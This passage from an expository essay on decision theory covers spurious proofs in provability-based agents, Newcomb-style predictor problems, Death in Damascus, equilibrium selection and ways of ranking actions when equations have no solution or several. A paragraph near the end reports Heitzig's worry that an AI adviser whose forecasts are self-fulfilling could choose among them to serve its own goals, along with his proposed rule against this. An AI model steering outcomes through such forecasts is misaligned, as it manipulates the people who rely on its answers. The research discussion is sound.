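Provability conditionals can also violate reversibility when there is only one solution. In the switch model without intervention, all three variables are 0. Let x be A = 0, y be B = 1 and w be C = 1. Since y and w are both false, both premises are vacuously true, but the conclusion, "if A = 0 then B = 1", is false. Reversibility holds here if the conditionals are read as interventions, because setting A to 0 and B to 1 leaves C at 0, which makes one premise false.

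The five-and-ten problem instead arises from a failure of C1 in Halpern's list, the rule that a variable cannot have two different values under the same supposition. C1 fails whenever PA refutes x, because □(x → y) then holds for every y. Once PA has proved that the agent will not take the ten, it proves both that taking the ten pays 10 and that taking it pays 0. Nesov's rule in effect restores C1 for suppositions about the agent's own action, because PA cannot prove that an agent following the rule will not take a given action.

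### A wrong answer that is not vacuous

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which a conditional can be untrustworthy even when nobody can prove its premise false, or when doing so takes a much longer proof than the conditional itself. Action 2 gives a utility U of 5. Action 1 gives a utility of 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

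PA is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10. But PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10", because the agent takes action 1 on no other condition.
2. PA can check that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that the payoff is 10.
3. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
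4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. So PA is inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

PA therefore proves "if A = 1 then U = 0", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. If it did, "if A = 1 then U = 10" would be vacuously provable and the agent would take action 1. So the conditional is not spurious in the earlier sense, and C1 holds for the payoff of action 1. But the conditional still gives the wrong payoff for action 1, because [A←1](U = 10) is true.

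Nesov's rule doesn't help. It would have the agent begin by taking action 1 if PA proves that it won't. PA would then also prove that the agent does take action 1, so this too could happen only if PA were inconsistent. The rule makes action 1 possible only in structures where PA is inconsistent, and there action 1 has a payoff of 0. This did no harm in the five-and-ten problem, because the value of the bills doesn't depend on whether PA is consistent. Benson-Tilsen's guarantee doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the true payoff of the chosen action is always provable.

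Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a similar case in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason. The agent concludes that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it doesn't cross. Demski objects that the agent rejects crossing because it would be a sign of the agent's own insanity, and that the argument for this is circular. On one interpretation he considers, choosing by proof is essentially a version of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for.

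## Choosing a reading for an agent's own action

An agent that asks what would follow from each of its options has to settle several things that the equations leave open. It can take them in this order:

1. Decide which equation each option replaces.
2. Count the solutions that remain under each option.
3. Choose a reading, in case some option leaves no solution or several.
4. Compare the payoffs of the options on that reading.
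5. Check that the payoff of the chosen option agrees with what then happens.

The first step, choosing which equation to replace, affects all the others because the same option may leave no solution when we replace one equation and exactly one when we replace another.

### Setting the act or the deliberation

Suppose a predictor has studied how an agent deliberates and has predicted whether it will do 0 or 1. Let D be the outcome of the deliberation, A the act (for now, not the A of the switch model) and P the prediction. The agent does what it has decided, the prediction is accurate, and the agent decides on the best reply to the prediction it expects:

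A = D, P = D, D = best(P)

The best reply is best(P) = P if the agent earns money by matching the prediction, and best(P) = 1 − P if it earns money by mismatching.

The loop runs between D and P and doesn't pass through the act, A. Replacing the equation for A is the obvious way to ask "what if I did 1?", but it leaves the loop in place. Replacing the equation for D breaks the loop.

| Game | Left after A←a | Solutions | Left after D←d | Solutions |
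|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching | P = D, D = P | 2 | A = d, P = d | 1 |
| mismatching | P = D, D = 1 − P | 0 | A = d, P = d | 1 |

Setting the act removes the self-reference only if every loop passes through the act. This would be true if the predictor somehow responded to the act itself, with P = A and A = best(P).

Philosophers know the mismatching game as Death in Damascus. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) discusses a version in which Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she survives only if Death goes to the other city. She values her life at $1,000, and Death, who predicts perfectly, chose his city yesterday. If she is sure she will choose one city, she should choose the other. After A←a there is no solution, so the equations give her no reason to prefer either city. If she sets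 D instead, she dies either way but saves $1 by staying.

Suppose the payoff in the matching game is 10 for matching on 1, 5 for matching on 0, and 0 for a mismatch. After A←1, the payoff is 10 in one solution and 0 in the other. After A←0, it is 5 in one and 0 in the other. If the agent sets D instead, the payoff is 10 when D is set to 1 and 5 when D is set to 0.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies decision theories by what each one sets. Causal decision theory sets the act. Functional decision theory sets the agent's decision rule, which determines what the agent does given what it observes. Evidential decision theory sets nothing and treats the act as evidence.

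The main example is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box, or that box together with a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that one. Setting the act leaves her prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes is $1,000 better. Setting the decision rule changes her prediction too, so taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. Both interventions leave one solution, because taking both boxes is the best reply to either prediction and the original model has no loop. The agent therefore cannot use the number of solutions to decide which equation to replace.

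Each choice corresponds to a different experiment. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an experimenter can measure the effects of acts by assigning them to similar agents at random, in a way the predictor cannot foresee. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would then be full equally often for both acts. The experimenter can also assign decision rules at random. If the predictor then examines the agents, those with the one-box rule will find the box full 99 percent of the time, and the others 1 percent of the time. The situation of an agent whose code the predictor has read seems closer to the second experiment, since nobody overrides the agent's decision at the last moment.

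### When the agent sees the prediction

If the agent can see into both boxes, its rule may respond to the prediction, and we have already seen that some response rules then leave no solution or several. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the rule instead of the act. The predictor fills the box exactly if the agent would take one box *on seeing it full*. With a perfect predictor, the four possible rules compare as follows:

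| If full, take | If empty, take | Predicting the act | Predicting the response to a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | full, $1,000,000 | full, $1,000,000 |
| one | both | two solutions: full, $1,000,000, or empty, $1,000 | full, $1,000,000 |
| both | one | no solution | empty, $0 |
| both | both | empty, $1,000 | empty, $1,000 |

Every rule now has one solution, but the predictor promises less. In the third row the agent takes only one box and finds it empty, so it is no longer true that she fills that box if and only if the agent takes it alone. However, she can keep this weaker promise for any program.

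### Which computations count as the same

Under the equation P = D, the prediction would be different if the deliberation came out differently, which is odd if the predictor finished yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain this with two calculators that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the same function, so someone who sees 7336 on one can expect 7336 on the other. An agent that follows their theory supposes that its decision function has a different output and that everything that depends on that function changes accordingly.

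The agent's model then contains a variable for the output of the procedure that is using the model. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this self-reference is harmless, because the agent does not need to know the variable's value to set it. They do not explain how the agent could learn which other things depend on its function, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Their formula takes the graph of dependencies as given, much as causal decision theory takes a causal graph as given.

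William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and none wherever ours prints one. We could say that it computes the negative of each sum, or equally that it computes the same sum and its makers use the minus sign for positive numbers. MacAskill thinks no further fact decides between these descriptions. Whether a predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent would then be a matter of interpretation, and so would the theory's advice. He argues that a looser criterion for running the same algorithm would not help, because some part of the economy might happen to mirror the agent's computation, and supposing a different output would then mean supposing a different economy.

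One reply is that notation does not matter as long as knowing one output helps the agent work out the other. If the agent can derive what the predictor's program returns by assuming that its own program returns 1, then the prediction depends on D in the relevant sense. This test is useless when one already knows both answers, as with an easy sum, but an agent that is still deliberating does not yet know its own output.

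That deals with the minus signs fairly well, but it leaves open what the derivation may use. MacAskill also describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An agent that learned its own decision could infer something about this prediction, but only through its nationality. The prediction and D both depend on nationality, N, and setting D does not change the prediction. So the test has to exclude inferences that run through a common cause. It also has to exclude the spurious proofs described in the previous section.

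For software, we can sometimes check the equation directly. If the predictor reads the agent's code before each prediction, we can edit the code and see whether the prediction changes. But if the "predictor" is a second copy of the agent already running elsewhere, editing one copy does not show what would have happened if the shared program had returned something else. MacDermott and colleagues say we do not yet know, even in principle, how an agent could find this out.

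### Several agents who adjust to each other

A similar choice arises when the loop runs between different agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and who decides whether to go to university. The only input to a firm's hiring system is whether she went. A job adds 5 to her payoff, and university subtracts 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

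Each side's policy is a best reply to the other's, so the policies form a loop with several solutions. In one kind of equilibrium, the worker never goes to university and gets 5. In another, she goes half the time if she is hard-working and never if she is lazy, and gets 4 on average. In a third, she always goes and gets 3.5.

If she is forced to go to university, her average payoff depends on whether the hiring system is told about this before it chooses its policy. If it isn't told, its policy stays as it was, and her average payoff could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, because in the first kind of equilibrium no graduates apply and the system may treat them in any way. (Hammond and colleagues list only the two endpoints.) If it is told, it will hire her, since hiring a worker of unknown type is better for it than rejecting her, so the only possible answer is 3.5.

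The first question is about an intervention after the agents have chosen their policies. The second is about an intervention before they choose, so the other agents can respond to what the agent is going to do. Settings A and D differ in the same way.

When several answers remain, Hammond and colleagues return the full set. One can then check whether some equilibrium meets a condition, compute the highest and lowest values, or put probabilities on the policies. An agent that has to act must choose one of these approaches, because they can recommend different actions.

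### Payoffs in the switch model

We can see how much the choice of reading matters by adding a payoff U to the switch model, in which A again takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Let U = 5 if A = 0, and U = 10·B otherwise. No other variable depends on U, so adding it does not change the number of solutions. Setting A to 0 gives U = 5, setting it to 1 leaves no solution, and setting it to 2 leaves two solutions, one with U = 0 and the other with U = 10.

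An action's guaranteed payoff is the largest u for which "if I did this, I would get at least u" is true. Its best possible payoff is the largest u for which "if I did this, I might get at least u" is true. Let p be the probability that B = 1 after A←2.

| How the agent ranks actions | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 2 | It chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guaranteed payoff, all-solutions reading | 5 | 10, vacuously | 0 | A = 1 |
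| guaranteed payoff, existence-plus-all reading | 5 | none | 0 | A = 0 |
| best possible payoff, some-solution reading | 5 | none | 10 | A = 2 |
| expected payoff | 5 | undefined | 10p | A = 2 if p > 1/2, A = 0 if p < 1/2 |

The reading in the first row has little in its favor, because an agent that uses it gives the highest rating to any action that leaves the equations with no solution. A programmer could easily build such an agent by accident, since in most programming languages a test of whether every item in a list meets a condition returns "true" for an empty list.

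Under Nesov's rule, the agent takes any action it has ruled out. The rule was safe because the agent never had to use it. Here the agent can set A to 1, but the equations for B and C would still conflict.

### Caution

An agent that uses the existence-plus-all reading and the guaranteed payoff gets at least what it expects, whichever solution occurs. The agent needs no probabilities, and neither the number of solutions nor how finely the model describes them matters.

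The agent should take "none" to mean that this model has no answer for A = 1, though it is easy to misread as a very low payoff. The cautious agent ranks A = 1 last, even though A = 1 cannot give less than 0 and A = 2 guarantees only 0. If B and C follow the cycle described earlier, B is 1 half the time, so someone who collects U at every step would get 5 on average from A = 1, the same as from A = 0. If A = 0 gave only 4, the cautious agent would turn down the better action. If the stakes justify it, the agent should look for a description of the process.

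Judging an action only by its worst solution can also make an agent miss much larger payoffs. If A = 2 had one solution that yielded 4.9 and a hundred that yielded 1,000, the cautious agent would still take the 5.

Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem by setting more variables. Setting both A to 2 and B to 1 leaves one solution, which gives the agent 10. The agent has to work out the effects of such combined actions from the equations, because composition can fail.

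### Optimism

Ranking actions by their best possible payoff is usually wishful thinking for a physical system. If B and C are genes or switches that are both off, they stay off after A←2, and the agent gets 0.

Suppose instead that B and C are the acts of two copies of the same program. B = C and C = B then mean that each copy does what it expects the other to do. If the program makes each copy find the solution with the highest payoff and play its part in it, both copies do 1 and the payoff is 10. Each copy is correct to expect the other to do 1, because the other follows the same rule.

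This argument supports setting a different variable. If both copies follow one program with output R, the equations should be B = R and C = R. Setting R to 1 then leaves one solution, with a payoff of 10, so the agent doesn't need optimism. Likewise, in the matching game, the optimist who sets A and the agent who sets D both choose 1.

If the other agents run different programs, an optimist has to expect them to be optimists too, and to agree with it on which solution is best. If two solutions have equal payoffs, one agent may aim for the first and another for the second, and the resulting state may not be a solution.

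### Probabilities

With a probability p for the better solution, the agent can simply compare 10p with 5. Caution and optimism are the extreme cases p = 0 and p = 1. (The probability does nothing for A = 1, where there are no solutions to share it.)

The difficulty is determining p. Equal weights give p = 1/2 and a tie between A = 0 and A = 2. In the earlier example, two extra variables that had no influence on B raised p to 2/3. With p = 2/3, A = 2 would be worth 6.67, and the agent would choose it.

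Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, make the rule for selecting an equilibrium an explicit part of the model, so one can intervene on it just as one can change the payoffs or remove a player. This is good practice because a reader can see the assumption and vary it, but it doesn't settle what the rule should be.

Asking an adviser for p may not help either, if p depends on what the adviser says. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will hear the answer and act on it. If the system announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the announced number becomes the true probability. Any of the three forecasts would therefore be accurate, and the system sets the startup's chance of success by choosing one. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to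 make this choice to serve its own goals.

He proposes reporting a set of probabilities chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The rule selects the smallest set that stays correct however people narrow it down and act on it. Suppose that the chance of success would be 0.4 if the system gave no answer, that higher forecasts never lower the chance, and that the effect of announcing a range lies within the effects of announcing the numbers in it. If the system must report an interval, the rule gives 0.1 to 0.4. The upper end is the chance without an answer, and the lower end is the forecast the founder would reach from there by asking repeatedly. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling forecast gives 0.1 to 0.9.

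An agent choosing between A = 0 and A = 2 could use such an interval for p. A = 0 is better if the whole interval lies below 1/2, and A = 2 is better if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent still has to choose between caution and optimism. Heitzig's rule keeps the adviser from steering the outcome but leaves this decision to whoever receives the answer.

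### Randomizing

In the mismatching game, the agent can create a solution by tossing a coin. Let D be the probability that the agent does 1, and suppose the predictor knows this probability but not how the coin will land. The best reply is to do 1 if the predicted probability P is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above. If P is 1/2, both acts are equally good, so any mixture is a best reply, and D = P = 1/2 is a solution.

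This works only if the agent may give any reply at 1/2. If the function "best" returned a single act at that point, there would still be no solution. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by describing the agents' replies with relations, which can permit several replies, instead of functions. They also cite a theorem that a game has an equilibrium in randomized policies if the agents meet a condition weaker than perfect memory of their earlier observations and decisions.

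Soares and Levinstein use an account by the philosopher James Joyce to follow the traveller's deliberation to such a solution. She begins 90 percent sure that she will stay, so staying is worth $100 to her and fleeing is worth $899. That makes her more inclined to flee, which makes it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, so she must recalculate. The process ends when she is 50.05 percent sure of staying and both options are worth $499.50.

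She might then toss a coin with that bias. But Death foresees how the coin will land, so P still equals what she ends up doing. She dies every time and never gets anything like $499.50. Randomizing restores a reliable solution only if the predictor cannot foresee the outcome.

Suppose that Death cannot foresee a coin toss, but that the coin costs money. If the traveller sets D, the toss is worth up to $500, because it gives her an even chance of living and every plan without a coin gets her killed. *Dicing with death* defends causal decision theory against this conclusion. If she is fairly certain that she will toss the coin, she should also think that Death's choice of city does not depend on where she ends up. Going straight to Aleppo then gives her a fair chance of survival without the fee. But once she is confident that she will go to Aleppo, she should expect Death there. Tossing an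 expensive coin is the best plan, but it is not a best reply to the prediction that she will toss it, so she again has to decide which equation she is replacing.

Which variable is random also matters. In the switch model, if an agent sets A to 1 with probability 1/2 and to 0 otherwise, the equations for B and C still conflict whenever A is 1. Only randomness in B or C could reconcile them, and the agent controls neither.

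When agents model each other, the circularity can extend to the hypotheses each one considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes two agents that each consider a class of policies the other might follow. If one agent adds the other's best policy to its class, its own best policy may change to one the other has not considered. The classes have to form a fixed point, meaning they already contain the best policies of the agents that use them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies one tool for such problems, the reflective oracle, to an agent that predicts its own actions instead of planning them. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and it can randomize when any definite answer would make itself false.

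### Comparing the forecast with the result

The test for agreement in the last step depends on the rule. A guaranteed payoff is right if the agent gets at least that much, and an expected payoff is right if it matches the average over many cases. In the switch model, suppose B and C both start at their actual value of 0. An agent that sets A to 0 expects 5 and gets 5. An optimistic agent sets A to 2, hopes for 10 and gets 0. An agent that trusts vacuous guarantees sets A to 1 and counts on at least 10, but if B and C cycle, it averages 5.

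*Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies agents that revise their causal models when the results surprise them. It defines a steady state as a set of beliefs and an action, where the action is best given the beliefs and its result does not change them. In a deterministic environment, the agent always ends up in a steady state. In some other environments, its best action changes back and forth forever.

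A forecast can pass this test even though the agent should have done something else, because the test covers only the action it took. The agent that took the five-dollar bill because of a spurious proof expected $5 and got $5. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, an agent that knows it sets the act thinks the opaque box has a 1 percent chance of being full. It expects $11,000 from taking both boxes, and such agents get that on average. But it values taking one box at $10,000, while an agent that sets its decision rule values it at $990,000. Testing the $990,000 figure requires running the experiment that assigns decision rules.

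Setting D can fail the test more dramatically. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100. The left box is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would go right, and she left a note saying so. Setting D to "left" also changes the prediction, so there is no bomb in the resulting counterfactual. Functional decision theory therefore recommends the left box with a forecast of no loss, but the agent who takes it burns to death.

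MacAskill thinks that anyone who knows what each box will do to them should simply take the better one. Defenders of going left argue that agents with that rule would almost never see a bomb, and nearly all of them would save $100. Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing with transparent boxes on similar grounds, since agents who would take both almost always find the second box empty. In applying the test, MacAskill compares the forecast with what happens to this agent, which has already seen the bomb, while the defenders compare it with the average outcome for everyone who follows the rule.
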